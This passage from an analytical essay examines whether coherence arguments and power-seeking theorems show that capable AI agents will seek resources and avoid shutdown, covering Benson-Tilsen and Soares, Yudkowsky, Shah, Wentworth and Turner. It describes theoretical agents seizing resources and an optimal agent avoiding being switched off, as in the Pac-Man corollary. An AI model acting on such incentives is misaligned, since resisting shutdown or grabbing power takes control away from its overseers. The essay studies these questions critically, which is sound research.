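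If the agent cares about its own acts, it can have the rule "never act in H", which ranks every strategy in which it burns or flips a bit in H below every strategy in which it doesn't. Its best option is then X111, which has a utility of 3 and leaves H alone. The agent is still coherent, because it has a complete and consistent ranking of histories and picks the top one. It still wants energy and burns a bit of A to get it. The proof of Theorem 2 fails for this agent because H no longer adds the same constant regardless of what the agent does in H.

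This rule against acting in H protects H better than a preference about its final state would. If burned bits in H returned to their old values before the end, an agent that only wanted H to end as 0101 would burn them and wait, while an agent that refused to act in H would still leave them alone.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) accepts that if agents can have arbitrarily strong aversions to kinds of action, we can't be certain that an agent will take any particular action. But he suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an attraction to seeking power is as likely as an aversion to it, so agents might still seek power more often than not. This is reasonable given complete ignorance, but developers who train a system to respect boundaries have some reason to expect aversions to be more common than attractions.

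Theorem 2 depends little on additivity. Suppose there is another region, C, that also starts as 0011, and utility is the smaller of the numbers of 1s in A and C, which isn't a sum over regions. The agent can get three 1s in each region without H and four in each with all four of H's bits, so it uses up H. Theorem 2 needs only a ranking of final states that ignores H. Theorem 3 does rely on additivity, because Δ measures how much the agent cares about one region whatever happens in the others.

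If the agent cares about H, the result depends on what it wants there. Suppose it gets extra utility v if H ends as 0101. Staying out gives 3 + v and burning two bits gives 4, so it burns them if v is less than 1 and stays out if v is more than 1. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold. If the agent instead gives each 1 in H a weight of 2, it burns the two 0s in A and uses the energy to turn H into 1111. This is why Benson-Tilsen and Soares think that an agent's caring about a region doesn't protect the people in it, since the agent rearranges the region to suit its own values, which may not be theirs.

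Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the case of the indifferent agent unsurprising. He compares it to his own indifference to the welfare of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning. He adds that the designers presumably set the weights and could easily make H's weight large. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would answer that human preferences are too complicated for a weight on 1s to capture, but as Thorstad points out, the theorems don't support that claim.

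He also suggests multiplying the utility of an act by the probability, γ, that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. In the example, burning H would then be worth 4γ. If staying out has a γ of 1 and keeps its value of 3, the agent stays out whenever γ is below 0.75. This depends on the agent estimating γ accurately, and Thorstad acknowledges that there is much to say in reply.

The last assumption is that extra resources never hurt. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reason that resources can only increase an agent's freedom of action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states a narrower claim that is strictly true. If a new set of options includes all the old ones, at the same values and with no added penalty, the best attainable value can't fall. But in practice, acquiring resources can take time or provoke a response.

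A short time limit is enough to remove the result in the Bit Universe. Reaching 4 takes three steps, so if the universe ends after two, the agent can get at most 3, and it can do that without H. Retaliation would also remove the result if burning a bit in H led someone to destroy two bits in A, because the agent would then end with at most 2. The model can't represent retaliation directly, because one region can affect another only through the agent's resources.

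Benson-Tilsen and Soares do consider trade, and conclude that the agent will cooperate only while it gains more by cooperating than by using force. If the people in H offered the agent one unit of energy to leave them alone, it would get 3 by accepting and 4 by burning two bits. An offer of two units would be enough.

### The limits its authors give

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that maximizing expected utility is intractable in any realistic environment, and that assuming an agent can do it means assuming the agent is more or less omniscient. In their view, the model indicates what a system that approximates maximization would do if it could work out how. They also note that real physics has no boundaries between regions, and that their agent stands outside the universe it acts on, which makes self-preservation awkward to model. They can stipulate that the agent loses all useful actions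 if certain regions enter certain states, but they call this kind of device "somewhat ad hoc".

Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to avoid dangerous behavior. Developers could choose not to build powerful agents that maximize or nearly maximize a utility function, or they could find a utility function with the right incentives for the regions where people live. MIRI describes a version of the first option, in which developers design highly capable agents that violate the model's assumptions and so behave safely even with the wrong goals.

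The first option matters for the suspected circularity because it treats maximization as a design choice. If a coherence argument showed that every sufficiently capable agent maximizes expected utility, developers could not build one that doesn't. Nothing in the model itself suggests that such an agent is impossible to build.

### What a coherence argument can borrow

The model shows how resources can be valuable to an agent that doesn't want them for their own sake. Access to H's energy raises the best utility the agent can reach from 3 to 4, so it is worth 1 unit of utility to this agent. A coherence argument that measures losses in units of energy needs this kind of connection between energy and the agent's goals.

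But even the maximizer in the Bit Universe can sometimes lose energy without losing utility. It needs two units and H contains four, so it could burn all four bits, throw away two units, and still end with a utility of 4. That would violate non-exploitability in a resource (never ending up with less of a resource and nothing gained in return), but the agent would do no worse by its own standards. The theorems therefore don't imply the coherence argument's premise that capable agents don't lose resources for nothing, even for agents that maximize. The premise would follow if we also assumed that the agent could always turn another unit into more utility.

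The theorems also cannot show that capable agents are maximizers, because the model's agent takes the best feasible strategy by definition. Tarsney also assumes maximization. He mentions that one might justify it by arguing that optimization eliminates agents that are open to sure losses, but he is skeptical of such arguments. If that justification relied on these theorems to explain why losing resources is bad, the reasoning would be circular.

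A coherence argument could avoid part of this problem by assuming only what the proof of Theorem 2 needs, which is an agent that ranks final states and picks the best one it can reach. Such an agent has a reason to want H's energy whether or not it satisfies independence, so an argument for independence could use that reason without assuming its conclusion. An argument against cyclic preferences would still assume its conclusion, at least when the cycle includes states that the energy would help bring about, because ranking those states already rules out the cycle.

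## 2018 to 2022: coherence measured by a resource

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a well-known statement of the coherence argument in AI safety, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues that we should expect a very capable AI system to choose as expected-utility theory describes, because an agent that chooses differently will give up things it wants and get nothing for them. He measures these losses in pennies, lives and apples.

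### Pennies, lives and apples

His first example is a money pump. Someone prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky admits that this assumes the agent prefers to have more money. For readers who object that the penny has only moved to someone else, he suggests considering the time spent on the swaps, which nobody gets back. He argues that losing time matters because an effective agent should sometimes be able to turn it into other things it wants. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, so the pizza example depends on it, as Omohundro's driving example did.

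In the next example, money matters only for the lives it can save. Robert, a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million, wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can buy a dialysis machine for $100,000, which will save three lives, or a liver transplant for $1 million, which will save one. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he could switch and save two more lives with $900,000 left over. More generally, if no single price per life separates the options he takes from the ones he refuses, he could save more lives with the same money. So if Robert saves as many lives as possible, he behaves as if he had put a price on a life, perhaps $500,000, even if he never thinks of such a number.

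This is only roughly true when the options are large. With $4 million left, Robert can't buy a program that saves 15 lives for $5 million, and he may have to settle for one that saves eight for $4 million.

Money has value here because every dollar could have saved lives somewhere else. The example assumes that Robert cares about lives and that money can save them, so the argument doesn't depend on a general claim about what agents want. But the example also assumes that he saves as many lives as possible, which is already a simple kind of maximization, so the argument derives only the consistent price.

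Yudkowsky then weakens that assumption. Suppose Robert cares more about saving children than old people, so the number of lives saved no longer measures how well he is doing. He gives up saving eight old people to save two children. On two other occasions, he gives up saving one child to save two old people. Overall, he saves as many children as he would have without these trades, but four fewer old people.

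The same thing happens to Alice, who has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. That is worse for her if apples have any value to her, whatever an orange is worth. If no set of relative values fits her trades, she could have ended with more of some fruit and no less of the rest.

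This version assumes only that Alice wants more of each fruit, and it derives the common scale on which she compares them. It doesn't need instrumental convergence, because the fruit is both what she wants and the measure of her loss, much like Gustafsson's sourings. However, it applies only to agents that want more of certain countable things and don't care how they get them.

Apples can also measure mistakes about probability. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 0.6 chance of landing heads and a 0.7 chance of landing tails. They would swap one apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because they value that promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They lose a fifth of an apple whichever way the coin falls.

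The last example is a version of the Allais paradox, a well-known experiment on choice under risk. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the same as the first, except that a coin flip comes first and half the time ends the game with nothing. Someone with both preferences will pay a penny before the flip to switch to the $5 million gamble. If the game continues, they will pay another penny to switch back.

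They could reply that they value the feeling of certainty. Yudkowsky accepts that people can care about feelings, but doubts that a minute of comfort is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million. This is sensible advice, but it rests on a judgment about which preferences are wise, because consistency alone doesn't rule out valuing the feeling.

He describes these demonstrations as intuitive arguments that coherence theorems ought to exist, and refers readers to real theorems such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. Roughly, under Wald's theorem, any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating (revising probabilities in light of evidence) from some starting point or is strictly dominated by a rule that does. He also concludes that if humans can't see a powerful AI system making such mistakes, it will look to them like an expected-utility maximizer.

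### Preferences over whole histories

In 2018 Rohin Shah accepted that conclusion but argued that it predicts nothing, because one can write a utility function like the twitching creature's for any behavior. One of his examples is a robot whose motors are controlled by a random number generator. If the robot breaks down, then by this reasoning it must have been maximizing a function that favored breaking down at that exact moment. Nobody can meaningfully exploit the robot, because it doesn't seem to have preferences that a trade could frustrate.

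Shah also imagines a universe without chance, in which an AI system can predict everything. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should be dangerous there too. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem adds almost nothing in such a universe, because most of its axioms are about lotteries. It still requires the system to rank outcomes consistently, but Shah finds it hard to believe that a catastrophe could follow from that.

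He suggests thinking of the theorem as a way of describing choices compactly. Ten possible outcomes give 45 pairwise choices, and if an agent's preferences are transitive, a ranked list of the ten outcomes describes them all. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers are still enough to describe all its choices. Those numbers could be anything, so the theorem doesn't restrict what the agent wants.

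A common argument for AI risk is that maximizing even a slightly wrong utility function would be disastrous. Shah replies with the example of a function that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others. If it mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe, it is slightly wrong, but maximizing it wouldn't be disastrous. The argument works for utility functions about large features of the world, such as whether people's experiences reflect reality, but coherence doesn't imply that an agent has such a function.

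Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed systems. He argues that this is a prediction about developers and their methods, and needs its own evidence.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) asks what coherent behavior over time would mean. He considers an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, then $50 to go to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. As with Grace's traveller to Paris, this is a mistake if the agent's preferences are only about the state of the world at each moment, but it need not be if they are about the whole course of events. No coherence theorem requires preferences to be about momentary states, and Ngo knows of no compelling argument that capable agents will have such preferences.

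He adds that the first kind would rule out some reasonable goals. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book in each of the next thousand years. The state of the world at any single moment would not show whether she had succeeded, since the records from earlier years could be lost or forged.

Testing for such preferences is also a problem, because the traveller never returns to exactly the same state. It is older and remembers the trip. Someone has to decide that these differences don't count before the trip can be evidence of incoherence. Ngo later added a note that he was no longer confident his definitions were useful, though he stood by the main point.

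Ronny Fernandez gave a different answer to Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He compares two programs for predicting a twitching robot. One repeatedly prints "it twitches again". The other models the universe, considers the consequences of different movements, and picks the movement that a utility function for twitching favors. Fernandez argues that the second program would be longer and predict no better, so the utility function doesn't help us understand the robot. This is a good reason not to call every object a maximizer. But we need to know how a system behaves before we can compare the programs, so the test gives no reason to expect that a utility function will be useful for describing capable systems.

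### Wentworth's reply and the exchange with Shah

John Wentworth thinks critics of coherence arguments have mostly attacked the wrong theorem. In a review of Yudkowsky's essay, he points out that the essay never mentions von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which takes probabilities as given. The results he considers central, such as Wald's and Savage's, derive an agent's probabilities from its choices. As he summarizes them, a system either acts like an expected-utility maximizer under some set of probabilities or throws away resources, meaning it could have had more of some resource without having less of any other.

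With Shah's construction, an observer can always find a utility function that fits the behavior. Wentworth's test requires the observer to choose a resource and a set of states first. If the system uses some of the resource to get from Y to X, the observer infers that it prefers X to Y. If the system could have reached the same final state using less of the resource no matter what happened, it isn't maximizing any utility function over those states, as measured by that resource. A battery-powered robot that twitches at random would usually fail this test, since it could have ended up in much the same place with more charge by lying still.

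Wentworth's favorite example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which needs energy to swim in search of food and has a limited supply. The claim that it uses its energy efficiently could be false, and if it were, biologists would learn something about the bacterium or about natural selection. A rock can also be described as maximizing a utility function for being a rock, but we learn nothing about the rock from that description.

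Shah agreed that coherence theorems have content in this setting, but listed three assumptions Wentworth had added to give them that content: there is a resource, the agent has no preferences about how it uses that resource, and the agent has preferences about other things the resource can affect.

The second assumption is easy to overlook. Shah notes elsewhere that it could make sense for him to give someone unlimited dollars for nothing in return. He might think they shared his goals and would spend the money better than he would, or he might value their happiness and find that unconditional gifts were the best way to increase it. An observer who saw only the money leaving his account would mistake this for waste.

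Wentworth asked how narrow a setting Shah had in mind, given that limited resources are everywhere and even bacteria have to use them efficiently. Shah replied that for any particular system, the extra assumptions will often be obvious and easy to supply. He objected to the abstract argument, which starts only from the claim that an AI system is intelligent and concludes that it will be dangerous. Wentworth called this a fair answer and said they basically agreed. He still thought many of Shah's readers had come away believing that coherence arguments apply to far fewer real systems than they do.

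The difference between a bacterium and a future AI system matters a lot for the suspected circularity. Biologists can measure how much sugar a bacterium burns and how far it swims, so they can check whether energy helps it get what it seems to be after. Nobody can do this for a system that doesn't exist yet and whose goals are unknown, so a general claim has to replace the measurements. In the same review, Wentworth says he would use instrumental convergence, which he thinks gives a strong argument that suitable resources will exist, at least for agents with a significant effect on the world. He adds that the coherence theorems don't contain this argument and that some of its steps are far from trivial.

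### The measuring stick of utility

Wentworth returned to the problem in 2022 and named it after the "measuring stick of utility", a resource of which more is always better, other things being equal, and whose amounts add across decisions. Money is the usual example. Someone who pays $1 for one upgrade and $1 for another has spent $2, just as lengths laid end to end add up.

He illustrates this with another pizza. A customer with anchovy pays $1 to change to pepperoni, $1 to change to mushroom, and $1 to change back to anchovy. Suppose the customer has m dollars at the start and a utility function U that depends only on the topping and the money left. The three purchases show that:

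- U(pepperoni, m − 1) > U(anchovy, m)
- U(mushroom, m − 2) > U(pepperoni, m − 1)
- U(anchovy, m − 3) > U(mushroom, m − 2)

Together these imply U(anchovy, m − 3) > U(anchovy, m), so the customer would rather have anchovy and $3 less, which can't be true if more money is better.

Wentworth concludes that some part of the description must be wrong. Perhaps the customer has no utility function over toppings. Perhaps the customer doesn't prefer more money given the same topping, in which case the three inequalities are consistent and the customer is just getting rid of cash. Or perhaps the customer cares about the history of toppings and likes to try them all. Then anchovy after the other two is a different outcome from anchovy at the start, and the inequalities no longer conflict. The resource lets an observer rule out one particular kind of utility function, over toppings and money, but it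 doesn't eliminate Shah's utility functions over histories.

Because payments can be added up, we know the customer lost exactly $3. If the customer had instead given a favor, a book and an hour of babysitting, we would need some other scale to compare the total with what they had before. The assumption that more money is better rules out the explanation that they wanted to lose it.

We only need to assume that extra money is never bad to show that no utility function over toppings and money fits the customer's choices. Even a customer so rich that $3 makes no difference would violate the inequalities. But that customer would have no reason to stop. To explain what is wrong with the cycle, and why a capable agent would avoid it, we must also assume that the agent has some use for the last $3.

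One commenter on Wentworth's post asked why he needed a resource at all, since anyone can see that the preferences are circular. Another asked why the circle would be a problem if nothing was lost. The first answered that a consistent utility function requires transitivity. That is true, but it only restates the theory that the coherence argument is supposed to justify. To persuade someone who doesn't already accept the axioms, the argument has to show that circular preferences lead to a loss.

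### Where the circle becomes explicit

Wentworth assumes that systems want the resource, then considers utility functions that don't increase with resources. He replies that we care about optimizers, which steer some part of the world into a small set of possible states, and don't much care about systems that maximize utility only in the sense that a rock does. He writes that resources are a very sensible measuring stick for optimizers "to the extent that we buy instrumental convergence". Money and energy help with a wide variety of goals, so he expects a wide variety of optimizers to want them.

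In this passage, a defender of coherence arguments openly uses the conclusion of argument B to support the first premise of argument A. If the two arguments have no support except each other, this makes the reasoning circular.

But Wentworth's wording also allows a reading that isn't circular. An optimizer, in his sense, is something that steers the world, and a system can do that without satisfying the axioms of expected utility. His passage also combines a claim about the world, that energy is useful for many goals, with a prediction that optimizers will want it. Physics and economics can support the first claim. The prediction then follows if the agents pursue outcomes and are good at finding means, as in Bostrom's version. Wentworth doesn't say whether he bases the prediction on this reasoning or on a coherence argument, and the passage is circular only if he relies on the coherence argument.

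The harmless reading assumes outcome-directedness. Wentworth sets aside the rock and the twitching robot because they aren't interesting, and he gives no argument that capable AI systems, unlike them, will be directed at outcomes. This is reasonable for someone building a theory of optimizers, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a future AI system will be an optimizer.

He gives a second reason for using resources as the measure. Intuitively, systems that throw resources away won't be very effective at steering the world. He puts this in terms of bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of states the world could end up in.

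For example, a robot might be in a room with ten two-way switches, which could end up in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. The robot has ten units of energy and needs one unit to set each switch. If it uses all ten units to set switches, it fixes the pattern completely and achieves ten bits. If it wastes three units driving in circles, it can set only seven switches, so it achieves seven bits and the room could still end up in any of eight patterns.

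An observer can count the patterns without knowing what the robot wants, or whether it wants anything, so this reason doesn't depend on the claim that agents value resources. It does depend on resources being useful, because the robot's waste matters only if setting switches takes energy. Instrumental convergence shares that premise, but the premise is about the physical world and doesn't refer to maximization, so the reasoning here isn't circular.

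The second reason shows only that a wasteful system steers less than it could have. It doesn't show that every capable system avoids waste. A robot with a thousand units of energy could waste half of them and still set far more switches than a careful robot with ten. And if the room had only seven switches, a robot with ten units could waste three and still set every switch, just as the agent in the Bit Universe threw away energy it had no use for.

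"Capable" has also changed its meaning. If it now means "good at steering the world", it is nearly true by definition that the most capable systems don't waste resources they need. But an AI system that answers chemistry questions very well is capable in the ordinary sense and may not steer anything. Wentworth himself describes the whole case for measuring by resources as intuitive and qualitative, and says it isn't yet a mathematical argument.

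### The argument, premise by premise

With Shah's additions written in, the resource-based argument has five premises and a conclusion.

| Step | Claim | Does it assume outcome-directedness? |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The agent can spend some resource whose amounts add, and doing so changes other things. | No |
| C2 | The agent has preferences about those other things, and none about how it spends the resource or the path it takes. | Yes, this is the assumption itself |
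| C3 | More of the resource helps the agent to get what it prefers. | Yes, since what it prefers are the things in C2 |
| C4 | A capable agent never ends up with less of the resource and nothing to show for it. | Yes, since C2 determines what counts as something to show |
| C5 | An agent that doesn't maximize expected utility over those things will, in some situations, end up with less of the resource and nothing to show for it. | Yes, for the same reason |
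| C6 | So capable agents maximize expected utility over those things. | Yes, through C2 to C5 |

Only C1 is free of the assumption. We can check it by looking at the agent's surroundings.

C2 needs support from outside the argument. One defense is that developers train AI systems by grading the results of the systems' actions, so training would penalize a system that ran around in circles, even if it strongly preferred circular histories. This argument is reasonable and doesn't use coherence theorems. It applies to systems trained this way, and it doesn't settle whether developers will also reward systems for following rules about how to act.

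C3 relies on instrumental convergence. To avoid circularity, it has to be a claim about what the resource can do. If the agent's preferences really are cyclic, there is a further difficulty. Money, like the driver's fuel, has no stable value to a customer who can only spend it on going around the same pizza toppings again. For the argument to work, the customer must also want something else that money buys, such as bread, and have settled preferences about it. One can then criticize the pizza preferences because they leave the customer with less money for bread, but one can't criticize all the agent's preferences at once in this way.

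C4 follows fairly naturally from C2 and C3 if the agent is good at choosing means and the resource is scarce enough to matter. C5 is open to other objections. Wentworth notes that even an idealized financial market, which wastes nothing, is not generally equivalent to a single expected-utility maximizer. Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can also avoid dominated strategies.

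As in Omohundro's version, the conclusion doesn't support the prediction that agents will seek resources, because C2 and C3 already give the agent a reason to want this resource. The conclusion adds that the agent is consistent in how it trades one thing for another, as Robert is when he puts a steady price on a life. Anyone using the argument to predict resource seeking would do better to stop at C3 and defend it directly, perhaps with the later proofs that most goals favor power.

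### Surplus, rivals and modest aims

Comments on Wentworth's 2022 post raise several doubts about whether real resources fit his description. One commenter points out that people get strongly diminishing returns from almost everything, so a resource can't be equally valuable at every level of wealth. Others reply that it doesn't have to be. The pizza inequalities support this reply because they require only that extra money is never bad, not that each dollar is worth the same.

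Money is worth less to the rich, as in Bernoulli's example of diminishing returns, so payments at different levels of wealth show the order of someone's preferences more reliably than their strength. Another commenter asks how a customer with a simple ranking of toppings would choose between certain pepperoni and a coin flip between mushroom and anchovy. The ranking doesn't determine the choice, so the pizza argument alone falls far short of establishing expected utility, which requires the theorems about uncertain choices.

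A different problem arises when other agents hold the resource. More energy in the world doesn't help an agent if an enemy controls it, so only the amount the agent controls should count. One commenter observed that this requires first defining who the agent is. Wentworth agreed and expected to solve the problem in later work. But he hoped to identify agents by first identifying resources, and if we have to identify an agent before we can identify its resources, there is another circularity in the definitions.

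The commenter who raised diminishing returns also doubts that one resource could suit every kind of goal. Energy is useful for transforming the universe, but an agent may have no such ambitions, or it may care more about how events unfold than how they end. Wentworth could answer that he isn't interested in such agents, but a system whose only goal is to keep one greenhouse warm does steer part of the world into a small set of states. It needs a certain amount of energy and may have no use for more. Past that point, C3 fails for this system, and so does the reason to expect C4.

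Some very useful things can't serve as a measure of loss. One commenter describes a person who has no money or contacts yet but understands the world so well that almost any project they start will succeed. That understanding gives them power, and applying it doesn't use it up. Another commenter makes the same point about screwdrivers, which people don't think of as being partly used up each time. Instrumental convergence covers such things, since Bostrom's list includes better thinking and better technology. The coherence argument can measure loss only by what an agent spends, so even a proof that understanding is useful for every goal wouldn't provide the measure it needs.

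This leaves what Wentworth considers the main question, which he calls the measuring stick problem. Suppose we have a simulation of a world with unfamiliar physics. What program could we run on it to find the resources? We couldn't look for money or energy, because there might be nothing we would recognize as either. We also couldn't look for whatever the agents there try to collect, because Wentworth wants a definition derived from physics that doesn't assume agents from the start. With such a definition, we could measure waste in that world before deciding which of its inhabitants, if any, were maximizing anything.

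## 2019 to 2022: what the power-seeking theorems assume

Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, set out to prove something close to the claim that resources are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had assumed that resources serve their agent's goal, and Turner wanted to show how common such goals are. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in certain environments most goals favor keeping options open. Their coauthor Shah had argued in 2018 that coherence alone predicts nothing. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2021.

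### A robot at a fork

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. Each process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy earns the most expected reward. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. When γ equals 1, the agent maximizes its average reward per step over the long run.

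Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed, vary R, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

Suppose a robot is at a fork in a corridor. The left turn leads to room A, and the right turn leads to a landing with doors to rooms B and C. Each door locks behind the robot, so it stays in whichever room it enters. The extra step on the landing doesn't affect its long-run average reward, so only the ranking of the three rooms matters. There are six strict rankings. The robot should turn left under the two that put A first and right under the four that put B or C first.

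The robot turns right more often only because two of the three rooms are on that side, so it doesn't need to want options for their own sake.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If V(s) is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get starting in state s, then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)].

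Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, and the fraction converts the total reward into an amount per step. Suppose the reward of each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Room A then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The landing has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws, because the robot can choose the better room. Turning right seeks power in this sense because it leads to the landing, which has the higher POWER.

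The building's layout makes the landing useful, and the calculation doesn't rely on any argument that capable agents are coherent. But it assumes that a goal is a way of scoring states and that the agent picks the best policy for that goal. The paper treats optimal policies as a reasonable model of highly intelligent agents, so it assumes maximization from the start.

### What "most" means

The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to rooms A, B and C in six ways, and Turner and colleagues call the resulting set of reward functions an orbit. A tendency holds for most reward functions if, ignoring ties, at least as many members of every orbit favor it as oppose it. In the orbit above, four members favor turning right and two favor turning left.

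The count doesn't measure how often anyone would give a robot each of these rewards. An even split also satisfies the definition of a tendency, so to show that a tendency is real, one also has to show that the opposite tendency doesn't hold.

### The main theorem

The paper's main theorem is about agents that maximize average reward. It compares the long-run possibilities open to an agent, where each possibility gives the share of its time that the agent eventually spends in each state. It might spend all its time in B, for example, or alternate between two states and spend half in each. Let D and D′ be two sets of such possibilities. The theorem has two conditions:

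- D contains a copy of D′. This means that one can swap some states in pairs so that every possibility in D′ becomes a possibility in D.
- Any other possibility that would be uniquely best for some reward function involves none of the states in D or D′.

If both hold, for most reward functions the best possibilities are at least as likely to include one from D as one from D′. If D also contains something outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, the opposite tendency doesn't hold.

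At the fork, D′ contains only "always in A", while D contains "always in B" and "always in C". Swapping A and B turns D′ into part of D, which meets the first condition. The robot has no other long-run possibilities, which meets the second condition. Room C is left over, so the tendency to turn right is stronger than an even split.

The proof relies on swapping the rewards of A and B, which turns any reward function that makes A best into one that makes B best. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so those that favor turning left can't outnumber those that favor turning right.

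A corollary applies this to shutdown. If an agent could remain forever in any of at least three states, then for each of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. Being switched off is one such state, and an agent can't leave it, so one that maximizes average reward tends to avoid it. In the paper's Pac-Man example, moving left leads straight into a ghost and a single game-over screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run possibilities. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

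### Where the conditions fail

Discounting can change the result. Suppose A gives a reward of 0.9, B gives 1, and C and the landing give nothing. With a γ of 0.5, turning left is worth 0.9 and turning right only 0.5, because the robot reaches B a step later. Another theorem in the paper covers every discount rate, but it doesn't apply to the fork because it requires everything the agent could do after one action to have a step-by-step copy after the other.

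Chance can also break the symmetry. Suppose the landing is slippery, so a robot heading for B slides into C one time in ten, and a robot heading for C slides into B just as often. Swapping rooms can't turn certainty of reaching A into a 90–10 mixture of B and C, so the main theorem doesn't apply. But with the same random rewards as before, turning right is still optimal 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 66.7 percent without slipping, so this is more a gap in the proof than a reason to doubt the tendency. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance makes their condition hard to satisfy, and they leave approximate symmetry to future work.

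A more serious difficulty is that optimal actions don't always seek power. In an example from the paper's appendix, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. Yet the first action is optimal for only a third of the random reward functions, because it is a detour for most goals even though it keeps more final states within reach.

Similarly, a driver on a one-way street who comes to five free parking spaces, one after another, loses an option with each space passed. But if every space is equally likely to be the best one, there is a 4/5 probability that the driver should pass the first, so under most goals the best choice is to give up an option. The theorem implies only that, for any given space, the driver probably won't park there.

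Power and optimality do go together when an agent must choose between actions that lead to separate sets of possible final outcomes. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

### Ranking actions instead of rooms

So far the robot has cared only about where it ends up. Suppose it always makes two choices between left and right. If it first turns left, it enters room A, and its second choice determines only which wall it faces. If it first turns right, its second choice determines whether it enters B or C. It has four possible action histories: left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right.

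A robot that cares about its own actions can rank these histories in any of 24 strict orders. Each history comes first in six of them, so 12 orders favor turning left first and 12 favor turning right. The tendency has vanished, even though the building and the robot's abilities are the same.

Turner showed that this happens in general. If two first actions leave the same number of later choices, the same number of histories follows each. Swapping the two groups of histories then turns any preferences that favor one action into preferences that favor the other. An agent with randomly chosen preferences over histories would, as he put it, look as if it were twitching at random. So most such agents, like Shah's twitching robot, would do nothing we would recognize as pursuing a goal.

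An agent with preferences over histories can still want options. For example, a robot that cares only about rooms can also rank histories, treating left-left and left-right as equally good. But if we permute the values of its histories, some of the resulting robots care a lot about which wall they face in room A, and these offset the robots that want B or C. So the strength of the tendency depends on which variations of a goal we count.

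A light with a switch shows how much this can matter. An agent first chooses whether to break the switch, which would keep the light dark. It then presses a button ten times, choosing red or green each time. If the switch still works, each press sets the light to that color.

| What the agent's preferences are about | Possibilities if it breaks the switch | Possibilities if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
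| The final color of the light | 1 | 2 |
| The sequence of colors it sees | 1 | 1,024 |
| The sequence of buttons it presses | 1,024 | 1,024 |

If every strict ranking counts equally, keeping the switch intact is best for two thirds of rankings of final colors, all but one in 1,025 rankings of color sequences, and exactly half of rankings of button sequences. Preferences over sequences of observations can therefore create a stronger tendency to keep the switch intact than preferences over final states. The tendency disappears only when the agent's rankings include its own actions.

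### Coherent preferences inherit the tendency

A reward function is a set of numbers that someone writes down, while the conclusion of a coherence argument is only that an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms. Turner connected the two in *When Most VNM-Coherent Preference Orderings Have Convergent Instrumental Incentives* (2021), where VNM stands for von Neumann–Morgenstern.

By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a coherent agent's preferences determine its utility function, except for the choice of a zero point and a unit. If the labels A and B are exchanged in every lottery, the new preferences also satisfy the axioms, and their utility function is the old one with the numbers for A and B exchanged. Relabeled preferences and permuted utility functions therefore match one for one. If two thirds of the utility functions in an orbit favor turning right, so do two thirds of the corresponding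 preference orderings.

Turner concludes that where the power-seeking theorems apply, learning that an agent is coherent gives us some reason to expect it to stay alive and keep its options open. But coherence over histories of actions and observations "tells you nothing about what behavior to expect", because preferences over those histories don't tend to favor staying alive or keeping options open.

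Coherence is evidence, though, only if incoherent agents behave differently. We can check whether they do at the fork. Suppose the robot strictly prefers one room in each pair. Its preferences can then form eight patterns, six of which are rankings and two of which are cycles. Suppose also that the robot plans ahead by working out which room it would choose on the landing and comparing that room with A.

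In one cycle, the robot prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It would choose B on the landing but prefers A to B, so it turns left. In the opposite cycle, it would choose C on the landing but prefers A to C, so it turns left again. Four of the six rankings lead the robot to turn right, and neither cycle does. If we learned that the robot's preferences form a ranking, the share of patterns in which it turns right would therefore rise from four in eight to four in six.

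This supports Turner's claim in a small case, but the support depends on how an incoherent agent plans. A less careful robot with the first cycle might turn right because it prefers C to A, then change course on the landing and enter B. In either case, the result is evidence that coherence leads to power-seeking. It gives no reason to expect a capable agent to be coherent.

### Coherent over what?

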